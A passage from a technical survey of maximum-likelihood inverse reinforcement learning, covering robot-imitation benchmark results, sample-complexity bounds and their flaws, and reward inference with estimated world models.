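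| Method | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 20 | −2 | −14 | 760 | 78 |
| GAIL | 2,816 | 3,302 | 1,113 | 1,154 | 3,016 |
| IQ-Learn | 2,981 | 4,176 | 3,961 | 4,363 | 5,227 |
| f-IRL | 3,075 | 4,376 | 4,464 | 4,572 | 5,244 |
| Single loop, state-only | 3,090 | 4,473 | 4,380 | 4,675 | 5,390 |
| Single loop, state–action | 3,122 | 4,087 | 4,505 | 4,984 | 5,241 |
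| Demonstrator | 3,593 | 5,098 | 5,344 | 5,926 | 5,351 |

One of the new method's two versions has the best score on every body, between 84 and 101 per cent of the demonstrator's. The method beats behavioural cloning by a very large margin, GAIL by a large margin on most bodies, and f-IRL mostly by a small one. The gap with f-IRL exceeds the reported uncertainty only on Ant, where the new method scores 4,984 ± 178 and f-IRL scores 4,572 ± 170, and taking the better of two versions on each body favours the new method. The comparison with IQ-Learn is also uneven, because IQ-Learn's training was unstable and its scores for Ant and Humanoid were therefore taken from its own paper.

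Results with five demonstrations appear in both the conference paper and the journal version, and the two disagree:

| Body | f-IRL, 2022 | Single loop, state–action, 2022 | f-IRL, 2024 | Single loop, state–action, 2024 | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,118 | 3,200 | 3,116 | 3,290 | 3,531 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,439 | 4,338 | 4,752 | 4,846 | 5,073 |
| Walker | 4,508 | 4,028 | 4,562 | 4,703 | 5,472 |
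| Ant | 4,682 | 5,190 | 5,124 | 5,157 | 5,857 |
| Humanoid | 5,338 | 5,252 | 5,400 | 5,282 | 5,339 |

The single-loop algorithm's score on Walker rose by 675 points from one paper to the next, and its ranking against f-IRL reversed on both Walker and Half-Cheetah. The state-only version, which looked good with one demonstration, trailed f-IRL on four of the five tasks in 2024. The single-loop algorithm and f-IRL are probably about equally good at imitation, and these experiments are too noisy to show which is better.

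Extra demonstrations made little difference to the single-loop method. With ten demonstrations instead of one, the state–action version's score went from 3,122 to 2,943 on Hopper and from 4,087 to 4,417 on Half-Cheetah. GAIL's score on Ant rose far more, from 1,154 to 4,234.

Zeng and colleagues also repeated the test in which an ant with two disabled legs has to run, using one demonstration from a healthy ant. In one variant they learned the reward on the healthy ant and then trained the disabled ant on it. In the other they gave the algorithm the healthy ant's demonstration and let it learn a reward directly in the disabled body:

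| Method | Reward learned in the healthy body | Reward learned in the disabled body |
|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | −1.04 | −11.78 |
| AIRL | 130.3 | −5.39 |
| f-IRL | 156.45 | 188.85 |
| Single loop, state-only | 187.69 | 221.51 |
| True reward | 320.15 | 320.15 |

An agent trained on the transferred reward scored 187.69, or 59 per cent of the score of an agent trained on the true reward. This was the best result of the four methods, though the paper gives no uncertainty for it. AIRL's score of 130.3 is identical to the one its inventors published in 2017, so it probably isn't from a new run.

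Learning the reward in the disabled ant's body worked better, at 69 per cent, but this is no longer maximum likelihood, because the demonstrator and the model have different environments. The algorithm instead looks for a reward that makes the disabled ant, when it moves as well as it can, visit states similar to the healthy ant's. This aim is sensible, but the likelihood argument doesn't justify it.

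### Wide networks and global optima

In 2025 Zhang and colleagues tried to close two of these gaps. They wanted a guarantee that doesn't need accurate Q values, and one that reaches the best fit even when the reward is a neural network. Their reward network has a single hidden layer of m units:

r(x; θ) = (1/m) Σⱼ bⱼ max(0, θⱼ·x)

The vector x describes a state and action and has length 1. Each bⱼ is +1 or −1, chosen at random and then fixed, so training changes only the θⱼ. A second network of the same form estimates Q.

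The network is made wide so that it behaves almost like a weighted sum of features. As long as no unit switches on or off, r is exactly linear in θ. When there are very many units, the weights of each need to move only slightly to change the output, so few units should switch. A nearly linear reward should give a nearly concave objective. Under the paper's theorem, L̂(θ, π) exceeds its tangent in θ by at most O(m^(−1/2)) for any fixed policy.

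If the objective were exactly concave, a short argument would finish the job. Let θ̃ be a stationary point and π̃ its soft-optimal policy. The gradient of L̂(θ, π̃) with respect to θ is zero at θ̃, so by concavity no other θ does better against π̃. For any θ, then,

L̂(θ) = min over π of L̂(θ, π) ≤ L̂(θ, π̃) ≤ L̂(θ̃, π̃) = L̂(θ̃),

which makes θ̃ a global maximum. A global maximum is a best-fitting reward, and calling it the true one still takes an assumption about known rewards, which the paper makes.

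The algorithm replaces exact evaluation with a single step of soft Q-learning per round. It samples one transition from s to s′ and computes the difference between Q(s, a) and r(s, a) + γ log Σ exp Q(s′, a′), where the sum is over the actions a′ available in s′. It then updates the Q network to reduce this difference, keeping the weights within a fixed distance B of their initial values. The policy and reward steps are unchanged. The stated rate is K^(−1/8), plus an error that vanishes as the network gets wider, which gives O(ε⁻⁸) steps. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the 2022 rate requires 100 rounds with exact values and the new one 100 million with sampled values.

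Zhang and colleagues also analyse a nested version, which takes k + 2 Q-learning steps in round k and needs O(ε⁻⁴) rounds. Its total is also about ε⁻⁸ Q-learning steps, and it simulates far fewer sequences for its reward updates, although they present the single loop as needing less computation.

Two of the assumptions go beyond mixing. The first requires that the inputs x not cluster near any plane through the origin, so that few of them lie where a unit switches. The second limits the difference between two Q networks' soft values relative to the average difference in their Q values over the actions taken. It can fail when the networks disagree mainly about actions the policy rarely takes, because those actions may strongly affect the soft value but have little weight in the average. The paper calls this assumption strong.

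The printed proof does not establish the single-loop rate because it replaces a difference of squared distances, ‖a‖² − ‖b‖², with ‖a − b‖², citing the triangle inequality. This step fails for a = 2 and b = 1, where the difference is 3 and the replacement is 1. A corrected proof would have to account for how far the ideal Q network moves each time the reward changes, as the 2022 proof does.

Separately, dividing by m keeps the norm of ∇r below 1/√m, so the squared norm of the objective's gradient is at most 4/(m(1 − γ)²) for *every* θ, including the random starting point. For a wide enough network, this is smaller than the O(m^(−1/2)) error the theorem allows, so an untrained reward satisfies the bound as well as a trained one. The same scaling undermines the concavity result. To change any reward by 1, the weights must move at least √m, and over that distance the paper's bounds allow the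 network to differ from its linear approximation by as much as 2. Parts of the appendix divide by √m, the usual choice in such analyses, but the bounds in the theorems come from dividing by m. The paper doesn't prove that width makes the problem nearly concave, though this may well be true.

The experiments again used soft actor-critic in place of the analysed Q-learning step, with ordinary networks of two 64-unit layers. With one demonstration and three random seeds, the method scored 3,263 on Hopper, 5,075 on Half-Cheetah, 5,182 on Walker and 4,920 on Ant. It beat f-IRL on all four, but IQ-Learn's published score on Hopper was higher, at 3,546. The Half-Cheetah score is almost 1,000 points above the state–action result of 2022, although both experiments used the same network sizes, learning rates and ten training episodes per reward update. The new theory can't explain that improvement,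 because the program was essentially the same as before.

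## From 2022: how many demonstrations are needed

An algorithm can find the best fit to its data and still return a poor estimate, because a small set of demonstrations may not be typical of the demonstrator. In the 2024 journal version of the single-loop work, Zeng and colleagues added a bound on how many demonstrations are enough. It covers rewards that are weighted sums of features and lie between 0 and some number C. Let θ⋆ be the demonstrator's true weights and θ̂ the weights that maximise the surrogate objective. According to the bound, with probability at least 1 − δ,

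L(θ⋆) − L(θ̂) ≤ ε whenever n ≥ (2C²/(ε²(1 − γ)²)) log(2/δ),

where n is the number of demonstrations. With C = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, n must be about 74,000. With γ = 0.99 it must be 7.4 million.

The robot experiments in the same paper used one or five demonstrations. This doesn't contradict the bound, which gives a number of demonstrations that is enough but may not be necessary, and which doesn't cover neural network rewards. The bound also allows for the worst case, in which half the demonstrations earn no reward and the other half earn the maximum of 10. Successive runs by the same trained robot usually vary much less.

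### A gap in the proof

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent numbers is likely to be from its expected value. For any single θ, the surrogate objective L̂(θ) and the true L(θ) subtract the same soft value, so they differ only in the reward they credit to the demonstrator. The discounted reward of one demonstration lies between 0 and C/(1 − γ), so with probability at least 1 − δ,

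|L(θ) − L̂(θ)| ≤ (C/(1 − γ)) √(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

With 74,000 demonstrations, the right-hand side is 0.05. Zeng and colleagues apply the inequality to both θ⋆ and θ̂, and the two errors add up to 0.1.

The inequality holds for θ⋆, which doesn't depend on the sample, but it doesn't cover θ̂, which was chosen because it scored best on these demonstrations. Similarly, one person who tosses a fair coin ten times is very unlikely to get ten heads, but if 10,000 people each do this, someone almost certainly will.

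The bound can fail as a result. For example, an environment might have a billion states, with the next state drawn uniformly at random whatever the agent does. Each state has an anchor action with a known reward of 0.5 and another action whose unknown reward has its own weight. If the unknown reward is really 0.5 everywhere, the demonstrator picks each action half the time. But 74,000 demonstrations contain almost no evidence about most states. Where no demonstration includes the unknown action, a higher reward for it would raise the soft value without raising the reward of the demonstrations, so the best fit sets that reward to 0. The fitted policy then takes the action 38 per cent of the time in those states, and L(θ⋆) − L(θ̂) is about 0.31, three times the bound's limit.

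The proof needs a uniform bound, one that holds for every candidate θ at once. If there are M candidates, we can require the bound to fail for each one with probability at most δ/M, which changes log(2/δ) to log(2M/δ). With a million candidates, this requires about 350,000 demonstrations. A neural network with 4,096 weights of 8 bits each has 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible settings, which would require about 450 million demonstrations. For continuous weights, we can apply the same argument to a fine enough grid of candidates.

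Weighted sums of features allow a better repair. If μ_demo is the demonstrator's expected feature total and μ̂ is the average in the recorded demonstrations, then L(θ) − L̂(θ) = θ·(μ_demo − μ̂). All the randomness is in one vector that doesn't depend on θ, so

L(θ⋆) − L(θ̂) ≤ ‖θ⋆ − θ̂‖ ‖μ_demo − μ̂‖.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a version of Bernstein's inequality that bounds the length of such a vector regardless of the number of features. If the weight vector and every feature vector have length at most 1, the repaired bound requires about 300,000 demonstrations for the same guarantee, four times the published figure. In the example with a billion states, the true weight vector has a length of about 16,000, so the bound would require far more demonstrations.

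### From the likelihood to the policy and the reward

If the demonstrator is soft-optimal for θ⋆, the gap L(θ⋆) − L(θ̂) is the discounted sum of divergences between the demonstrator's policy and the fitted one. With γ = 0.9, a gap of 0.1 means an average divergence of 0.01 per decision. Zeng and colleagues point out that this guarantee for the policy holds even when no action's reward is known.

A guarantee for the reward does, because every point on the line θ = 2 + 10w has a gap of zero. Even with "wait" as an anchor action worth 0, every θ between about 0.14 and 4.3 has a gap below 0.1, so the policy can be good even when the estimate of the reward is poor.

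In this example we can calculate the precision directly. After N observed decisions, the observed frequency of going has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). The formula θ = log p − log(1 − p)/(1 − γ) multiplies a small error in p by 1/p + 1/((1 − γ)(1 − p)), which is about 17.5 at p = 0.279:

| Observed decisions | Standard error of p | Standard error of θ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.25 |
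| 10,000 | 0.0045 | 0.08 |

The person waits two or three times on average before going, so 100 decisions come from about 28 demonstrations. That much data would leave an observer unsure whether θ is closer to 1 or to 3. More patient demonstrators make θ harder to estimate. If γ is 0.99 and θ is still 2, the standard error after 100 decisions is about 2.7, because a large change in the prize produces only a tiny change in how often the person goes.

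### Luck enters the surrogate objective

When transitions are random, the surrogate objective and the likelihood of the recorded actions can give quite different estimates.

Suppose 100 people each choose once between nothing and the toss of a fair coin that pays θ on heads. The toss is worth θ/2 on average, so a soft-optimal person takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ/2)). Fifty people take the toss, and 30 of them win. The likelihood depends only on their choices, which were evenly split, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ is 0. The surrogate objective instead matches the average features, which here means the number of wins. For the model to expect 30 wins, 60 people must take the toss, which requires θ = 0.81. The surrogate's estimate is higher because the 50 tosses produced 30 wins instead of the expected 25, and that luck is not evidence that people want the prize.

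If the true θ is 0, the standard error from 100 people is 0.40 with the likelihood and 0.69 with the surrogate, so the surrogate needs three times as many people for the same precision. Zeng and colleagues preferred the surrogate because it drops the likelihood's extra error term. In this example, though, the surrogate already contains random error from the coin, which the likelihood's extra term cancels.

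Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write the difference exactly. At temperature 1, and with no discounting,

−log-likelihood = surrogate loss + Σₜ (V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(sₜ₊₁)]),

where the surrogate loss is the soft value at the start minus the reward of the demonstrations. (The sum also includes the luck of the starting state.) Each residual is the amount by which the next state turned out better or worse than expected. The residuals average zero over everything that might happen, which is why the two objectives agree in expectation. If the transitions are deterministic, every residual is zero and the two agree on any dataset.

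The residuals also make the likelihood harder to maximise. A soft value is a convex function of the rewards, but a residual is one soft value minus an average of others, and a difference of convex functions is not always convex.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour demonstrate this with two decisions and two states, x and y. The agent starts in x. Action a leads to y for certain, and action b leads to x or y with equal probability. At the second decision, a earns θ_x in state x or θ_y in state y, and b earns nothing. The only demonstration takes b, happens to arrive in y, and then takes a. The table gives both losses at two settings of the weights and at the point halfway between them, with the surrogate losses calculated from the formula above:

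| θ_x | θ_y | −log-likelihood | Surrogate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.29 | 0.35 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.64 | 0.28 |
| −4 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.43 |

The likelihood is worse at the halfway point than at either end, so an algorithm that only takes small steps towards a better fit could not cross from one end to the other along this line. This can't happen with the surrogate loss, because it is convex. The example shows that the usual guarantee that gradient methods succeed doesn't apply to the likelihood, though it doesn't prove that they fail.

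### Why the error can shrink like 1/n

Under the bound in the journal version, making the gap in L ten times smaller takes 100 times as many demonstrations. In 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that ten times as many are enough if the reward is a weighted sum of features and the sample is large.

This is because L is flat near its maximum. If the curvature there is H, an error of e in θ lowers L by about He²/2. The error in θ typically shrinks like 1/√n, so the loss in L shrinks like 1/n. The 1/√n bound doesn't account for this flatness because it measures how much the whole objective could move, not how much a shift in its peak lowers L.

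In wait-or-go, about 160 demonstrations bring the gap in L below 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, by the usual large-sample approximation. The bound from the journal version, with rewards of up to 2, requires 30 million.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem concerns problems with a fixed number of steps, no discounting and known transition probabilities. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the feature totals from one demonstration to the next, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the surrogate loss at the best weights θ⋆. At temperature 1, for large enough n and with probability at least 1 − δ,

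(θ̂ − θ⋆)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ⋆) ≲ d_eff log(1/δ)/n + B² log²(1/δ)/(h n²), with d_eff = trace(ΣH⁻¹).

The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor", B is an upper bound on the length of the feature total, and h is the smallest curvature in any direction. The same expression also bounds the excess divergence between the demonstrator's distribution over whole trajectories and the fitted distribution.

d_eff is the effective dimension. If the transitions are deterministic and the demonstrator fits the model, it equals the number of features. Random transitions raise d_eff because they add to Σ without adding to the curvature. The coin example has one feature, but its d_eff is 3 because the choices contribute 1 and the coin's randomness contributes 2. This is why the sample size tripled.

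The quadratic argument works only close to θ⋆, so the proof must show that the curvature doesn't become too small between θ⋆ and the estimate. For a single choice between two options with rewards θ and 0, the soft value is log(1 + exp(θ)). If q is the probability of choosing the first option, the second derivative is q(1 − q) and the third is q(1 − q)(1 − 2q), whose absolute value is never larger than the second derivative. The curvature can therefore change by at most a factor of e when θ changes by 1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a similar inequality, called pseudo-self-concordance, between the third and second derivatives for longer problems.

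The sample has to be large enough for the estimate to fall within the region where this control is tight. For 95 per cent confidence, the constants in their proof require about 300 records of a single choice between options worth θ and 0 if θ is 0, but about 30,000 if θ is 6. Someone with θ = 6 turns the option down only once in 400 times, and those rare refusals carry most of the information about how much they want it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a bound that holds for any sample size and grows with the size of the weights the analyst allows.

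The theorem's main condition is that the objective curves in every direction, so h must be positive. If the analyst removes any flat directions, the theorem still applies to the others. Unlike some earlier results on recovering rewards, it doesn't require the demonstrator to visit every state reasonably often.

### What no estimator can beat

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a lower bound on the error of every possible method. For any set of weights and any small region around it, once n is large enough, every estimator has a squared error of at least cd/n for some weights in that region, with probability at least one half. Here d is the number of features, the temperature is 1, and the error is weighted by curvature as before. The proof packs at least 8ᵈ candidate rewards so closely together that no method can reliably tell them apart from n demonstrations. The constant c is only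 about 0.00014, so the result confirms the 1/n rate but is of little use for choosing a sample size.

With deterministic transitions, the surrogate estimate matches this limit up to constant and logarithmic factors. With random transitions it may not, because d_eff can be much larger than d. When the model is correct, the likelihood has an effective dimension of exactly d, because randomness in the transitions doesn't affect it. However, the likelihood may be hard to maximize. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm is both statistically optimal and fast enough to run, even with small tables of states and actions.

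A classical technique suggests a partial answer for large samples. An analyst can maximise the surrogate, which is convex, and then take one Newton step on the likelihood. In the coin example, this moves the estimate from 0.81 to −0.02, very close to the maximum-likelihood estimate of 0. Under standard conditions, one step is enough to reach the best possible precision as n grows. The open question concerns a guarantee for a given number of demonstrations, which this result doesn't provide.

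### More data from the wrong model

The 1/n result doesn't require the demonstrator to be soft-optimal. If no reward in the class explains the behaviour, θ⋆ stands for the weights that come closest to it, and the bound becomes

divergence of the fitted model ≲ divergence of the best model + d_eff log(1/δ)/n + smaller terms.

More demonstrations shrink the terms that depend on n but do not change the first term. This helps prediction, because the fit approaches the best the model allows.

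It is much less reassuring for someone who wants to know what the person values. In the earlier example, the person has θ = 2 and a discount factor of 0.5, but the observer believes the discount factor is 0.9. The wrong model fits the behaviour perfectly, so even the first term is zero. After 10,000 decisions the observer's estimate of θ is about 11.5, with a standard error of 0.16. The standard error correctly describes how much the estimate varies between samples, but the true value is about 60 standard errors away.

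### Copying needs no more data than inferring a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning uses access to the environment, which behavioural cloning doesn't need, but the known bounds don't show that it generally needs fewer demonstrations as a result.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare their theorem with the results on cloning in Foster, Block and Misra's *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). That paper measures error by the squared Hellinger distance between distributions over whole trajectories, Σ(√P − √Q)², which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that never overlap. For maximum-likelihood cloning, the distance shrinks like 1/n if the class of policies contains the demonstrator's and isn't too large. A small distance limits how much worse the copy can perform than the demonstrator, whatever the reward.

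When the log-probabilities of actions are built from d features, cloning reaches a rate of d/n. Learning a reward with d features reaches the same rate in deterministic problems. The choice between them therefore depends on whether the reward or the policy needs fewer parameters. Rust's bus model has two cost parameters, whereas cloning Harold Zurcher with a separate replacement probability for each mileage interval takes 90. On these rates, cloning would need about 45 times as many records for the same accuracy. Cloning would need fewer records for a driver who follows a simple habit that no simple reward would produce.

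Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour adapt the same method of proof to the likelihood of recorded actions. Their guarantee holds for any number of demonstrations, and its general form also covers rewards that aren't weighted sums of features. But it assumes that the maximum of the likelihood has been found. If the model is wrong, the guarantee also depends on the largest ratio, over all trajectories, of the demonstrator's probability to the model's. This ratio can be infinite even when the average divergence is small.

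### Estimating the whole set of rewards

Another approach estimates the entire feasible set of rewards instead of choosing one. Alberto Metelli and co-authors have studied how many samples this takes when the analyst can sample transitions from any state and action. Belomestny and colleagues describe this work as covering both efficient methods and lower bounds on the number of samples.

In wait-or-go the feasible set is the line θ = 2 + 10w. Errors in the estimated frequency of going shift the line up or down. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities also tilt it. If an analyst wrongly believes that each wait has a 1 per cent chance of ending the episode, the estimated line is θ = 1.73 + 9.17w. The error in θ is then 0.27 at w = 0 and 4.4 at w = 5. More data bring the estimated line closer to the true one but do not reduce the range of rewards it allows.

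### Two-step estimators with error bounds

Two papers from 2025 return to Hotz and Miller's two-step approach and bound its error for a given amount of data.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* trains an ordinary classifier to predict actions and then solves

Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γE[Q(s′, a′)],

where g is the known reward of the anchor action and a′ is the anchor action in the next state. This Q isn't the demonstrator's own value function. For the anchor action it is the v in Cao and colleagues' anchor equation with the sign reversed, so the equation is again linear and standard regression methods can solve it. The reward for action a is Q(s, a) minus the anchor action's Q, plus g(s). In wait-or-go, Q is log 0.721/0.1 ≈ −3.28 for waiting and log 0.279 ≈ −1.28 for going, and the difference gives θ = 2.

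The paper's bounds have separate terms for the classifier's error and the regression's error, which helps an analyst see which step would benefit most from more data or a better model. In the example, dividing by 0.1 makes any first-step error in the log-probability of waiting ten times as large in the second step.

This matters most when the demonstrator rarely takes the anchor action. If someone waits only 1 per cent of the time, 1,000 decisions contain about ten waits and the standard error of θ is about 3.1, compared with 0.25 in the original problem. In the paper's experiments, the new method was more stable than DeepPQR, an earlier neural-network method, when anchor actions were rare or there were many possible actions.

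Belomestny and colleagues estimate the policy by penalised maximum likelihood and, instead of using an anchor action, select the feasible reward with the smallest average square over the demonstrator's decisions. Their data are one long record of N consecutive decisions. Because neighbouring decisions resemble each other, the record is equivalent to about N/τ independent observations, where τ is the number of steps the process takes to become nearly independent of its starting state. If the class of policies has D parameters and contains the demonstrator's policy, the average squared error of the reward is at most of order Dτ/N, apart from logarithms and a factor of the temperature squared.

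If the analyst assumes only that the demonstrator's values vary smoothly with the state, the squared error shrinks much more slowly, like N^(−2b/(m + 2b)), where m is the number of state dimensions and b is roughly the number of bounded derivatives. For a robot arm with 14 dimensions and b = 2, halving this error takes about 23 times as much data. Belomestny and colleagues prove that no estimator can improve this exponent. When the transition probabilities are unknown, they approximate these probabilities with a limited set of basis functions, which adds an error that falls as the set grows.

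The error bound for the exact least-squares reward doesn't contain 1/(1 − γ), the factor that made errors so large with the anchor action, because the second step is an orthogonal projection, which can't make an error larger. In wait-or-go, 100 decisions give the least-squares rewards standard errors of 0.08 for waiting and 0.01 for going, compared with 0.78 for θ when waiting is the anchor. But the estimates converge to −0.19 for waiting and 0.05 for going, the same rewards that IQ-Learn selects with a very weak penalty. If the person's true rewards are 0 for waiting and 2 for going, more data will shrink the standard errors, but the estimates will still converge to the wrong values.

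## From 2023: learning from a fixed dataset with an estimated world model

The single-loop algorithm compares demonstrations with fresh simulations in every round. A hospital can't produce these simulations by trying out treatments on patients, and a car maker can't let a half-trained policy drive in traffic. In such cases the learner has only records, and must estimate from them both what the demonstrator wanted and how the environment responds to each action. Researchers call the second estimate, a set of transition probabilities, a world model.

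Errors in the world model can cause errors in the inferred reward. Suppose the demonstrator in wait-or-go has θ = 2 and can wait as long as they like, but the analyst's world model wrongly gives each wait a 10 per cent chance of ending the episode. The demonstrator goes 27.9 per cent of the time. Because the analyst believes that each wait risks losing the prize, they infer that the demonstrator values it less than they really do. The θ that reproduces the behaviour in the analyst's model is 0.45.

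### Planning inside a penalised world model

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, extended maximum likelihood to this setting. Their method, offline ML-IRL, first appeared at a conference in 2023 and has three steps:

1. Fit a world model P̂ to recorded transitions. These can come from anyone, including people much less skilled than the demonstrator.
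2. Give every state–action pair a penalty U(s, a), a number at or below zero that is more negative where the world model is less certain.
3. Find the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable, assuming that the demonstrator plans inside P̂ and receives r + U plus the entropy bonus.

Without the penalty, a policy trained inside the world model tends to exploit the model's errors, for example by choosing moves that the model wrongly predicts will lead somewhere valuable. Step 3 uses the single-loop update with sequences simulated in P̂, and converges at the same K^(−1/2) rate, up to the error in the value estimates.

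### Splitting the likelihood in two

In this model, the log-probability of an action is

log π_θ(a | s) = r(s, a; θ) + U(s, a) + γE_P̂[V_θ(s′)] − V_θ(s).

When the demonstrator and the model shared the same transitions, summing over time cancelled every soft value except the first. Now the demonstrator's next states follow the true probabilities P, while the expectation uses P̂. Adding and subtracting γE_P[V_θ(s′)] at each step restores the cancellation and leaves the difference as a separate term:

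L(θ) = L̂(θ) + M(θ), where

L̂(θ) = E_demo[Σₜ γᵗ(r(sₜ, aₜ; θ) + U(sₜ, aₜ))] − E[V_θ(s₀)]

M(θ) = E_demo[Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹(E_P̂[V_θ(s′)] − E_P[V_θ(s′)])].

L̂ is the surrogate objective and M is the model mismatch. In wait-or-go, with the faulty world model and no penalty, the soft value at θ = 2 is 2.87 instead of 3.28, so the surrogate is 1.59 − 2.87 = −1.28. The world model's estimate of future value after each wait is too low by 0.9 × 0.1 × 2.87 ≈ 0.26. The discounted number of waits is 2.05, so the mismatch is −0.53. The surrogate and the mismatch add up to −1.81, which is also the sum of the actions' log-probabilities computed directly.

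Computing M requires knowing P, so Zeng and colleagues maximise L̂ alone. This matters when the world model is wrong. In the example, the likelihood peaks at θ = 0.45 and the surrogate at 2.05. The surrogate's estimate is close to the true θ only by luck (if the true θ were 0, the estimate would be 0.38). Its fitted policy goes 42 per cent of the time.

### Which transitions the data must cover

The mismatch is an average over the state–action pairs the demonstrator visits. A poor estimate of what follows some other action doesn't enter it. Zeng and colleagues show that

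|L(θ) − L̂(θ)| ≤ (γC_v/(1 − γ)) × E_visited[Σₛ′ |P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)|],

where C_v = (C_r + C_u + log |A|)/(1 − γ) is a limit on the soft value, C_r and C_u limit the sizes of the reward and the penalty, and |A| is the number of actions. The bound is loose. In wait-or-go, with rewards of up to 2, it allows a mismatch of 9.9 where the real one is 0.53.

Let Ω be the set of state–action pairs the demonstrator visits with positive probability, and S_E the set of states visited. Estimating a distribution over |S_E| possible next states from N samples gives a total error of order √(|S_E|/N). Requiring this to be small for every pair in Ω at once leads to the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reward θ̂ that maximises the surrogate satisfies L(θ⋆) − L(θ̂) ≤ ε if the data cover the pairs in Ω evenly and

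number of transitions ≥ (4γ²C_v²c²|Ω||S_E|/((1 − γ)²ε²)) log(|Ω|/δ),

where θ⋆ maximises L and c is a little above 1. For a grid with 100 states and four actions, all visited, with γ = 0.9, rewards and penalties of up to 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 24 trillion transitions. C_v itself contains 1/(1 − γ), so the requirement grows like 1/(1 − γ)⁴.

The theorem states how many transitions are needed and takes the demonstrator's average behaviour as known, so the number of demonstrations is a separate requirement. Ω is also larger than "what the demonstrator visits" suggests, because a soft-optimal demonstrator takes every action in every visited state with some probability. In Rust's model, for example, Harold Zurcher would occasionally replace a brand-new engine, so the theorem requires data on that too. Rare state-action pairs contribute little to the mismatch, so a proof that weighted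 pairs by how often they occur could require less data.

### What this leaves unknown about the reward

Suppose a doctor never gives drug B to patients with kidney failure, so the records don't show how it would affect them. For the fitted policy to choose B rarely enough, B must have a value of, say, −5. If the world model predicts recovery, and recovery is worth 10, then with γ = 0.9 the reward for giving B must be −5 − 9 = −14. If the model predicts death, worth 0, the reward is −5. Both rewards explain the records equally well, and the theorem doesn't establish which is right because it only concerns the likelihood of the doctor's actions.

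The penalty also assumes that the doctor avoids treatments on which the analyst has little data. A penalty of −14 on B would fully explain why the doctor avoided it, even with a predicted recovery and a reward of 0. But the penalty measures how little the analyst's dataset contains about B, and the doctor may have avoided B because of something in a textbook.

On pairs the demonstrator does visit, behaviour determines only the sum r + U. If the world model is correct but "go" carries a penalty of −0.5, the estimate of θ is 2.5 instead of 2. Under the theorem, this is not an error, because θ⋆ is the best reward for someone who plans inside the penalised model. More data doesn't always remove the difference. One common penalty is the largest spread that a set of neural networks predicts for the next state, which stays positive if the environment is itself random.

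### Results on recorded robot data

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded transitions from simulated robots. The "medium" datasets contain a million transitions from a partly trained policy. "Medium-replay" contains everything a learner recorded on its way to a set level of skill, and "medium-expert" adds a million transitions from an expert-level policy. The reward came from separate demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. The table gives average scores with five of them:

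| Body | Offline ML-IRL, medium | Offline ML-IRL, medium-replay | Offline ML-IRL, medium-expert | Behavioural cloning | ValueDICE | CLARE, best dataset | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,453 | 3,046 | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,350 | 3,512 |
| Half-Cheetah | 7,641 | 9,237 | 11,231 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 841 | 12,175 |
| Walker | 3,989 | 3,995 | 4,201 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 960 | 5,384 |

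ValueDICE matches the demonstrator's distribution of states and actions without inferring a reward. CLARE also learns a reward in a world model, but it matches the behaviour in all the data combined, which pulls it towards poor behaviour when most of the data are poor.

Offline ML-IRL had the best score in all six Half-Cheetah and Walker settings and in none of the Hopper ones. As the theorem would suggest, its scores were highest with the medium-expert data, which cover the demonstrator's states best. Cloning and ValueDICE used only the 5,000 demonstrated steps, so part of Offline ML-IRL's lead over them reflects its extra transitions. With those transitions, extra demonstrations made little difference. On Half-Cheetah with medium-expert data, the score was 10,812 with one demonstration and 11,276 with ten. The baseline results deserve some caution because CLARE's Half-Cheetah scores and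 standard deviations on two of the datasets are identical to two decimals with five and ten demonstrations.

To test the reward itself, the researchers learned it with medium-expert data, used it to label the medium-replay transitions, and trained a new policy on the labelled data. They report, from learning curves, that this policy performed similarly to one trained by running the whole method on medium-replay. With ten demonstrations, the whole method scored 2,890 on Hopper, 9,383 on Half-Cheetah and 4,093 on Walker. But the robot and its physics were the same in both datasets, so shaping terms in the reward would do no harm, which makes this a much easier test than making an ant run with two disabled legs.

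### When the demonstrator believes something else

This method uses the same world model to predict what would happen and to represent what the demonstrator expected to happen. One model can't do both when the demonstrator is mistaken, for example when someone walks to a café without knowing that it has closed.

The alternative is to estimate the demonstrator's beliefs together with the reward. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, fitted both at once, since behaviour depends on both. They were mainly trying to get more out of scarce transition data, and reported more accurate rewards and transition models on a synthetic problem and a transfer task. But behaviour alone can't separate the two. In wait-or-go, each of these pairs predicts going 27.9 per cent of the time:

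| Believed chance that a wait ends the episode | θ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | −0.11 |
| 0.3 | −0.39 |

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tie the beliefs to reality with a prior. They maximise the average over the data of

log π(a | s; θ) + λ log P̂(s′ | s, a),

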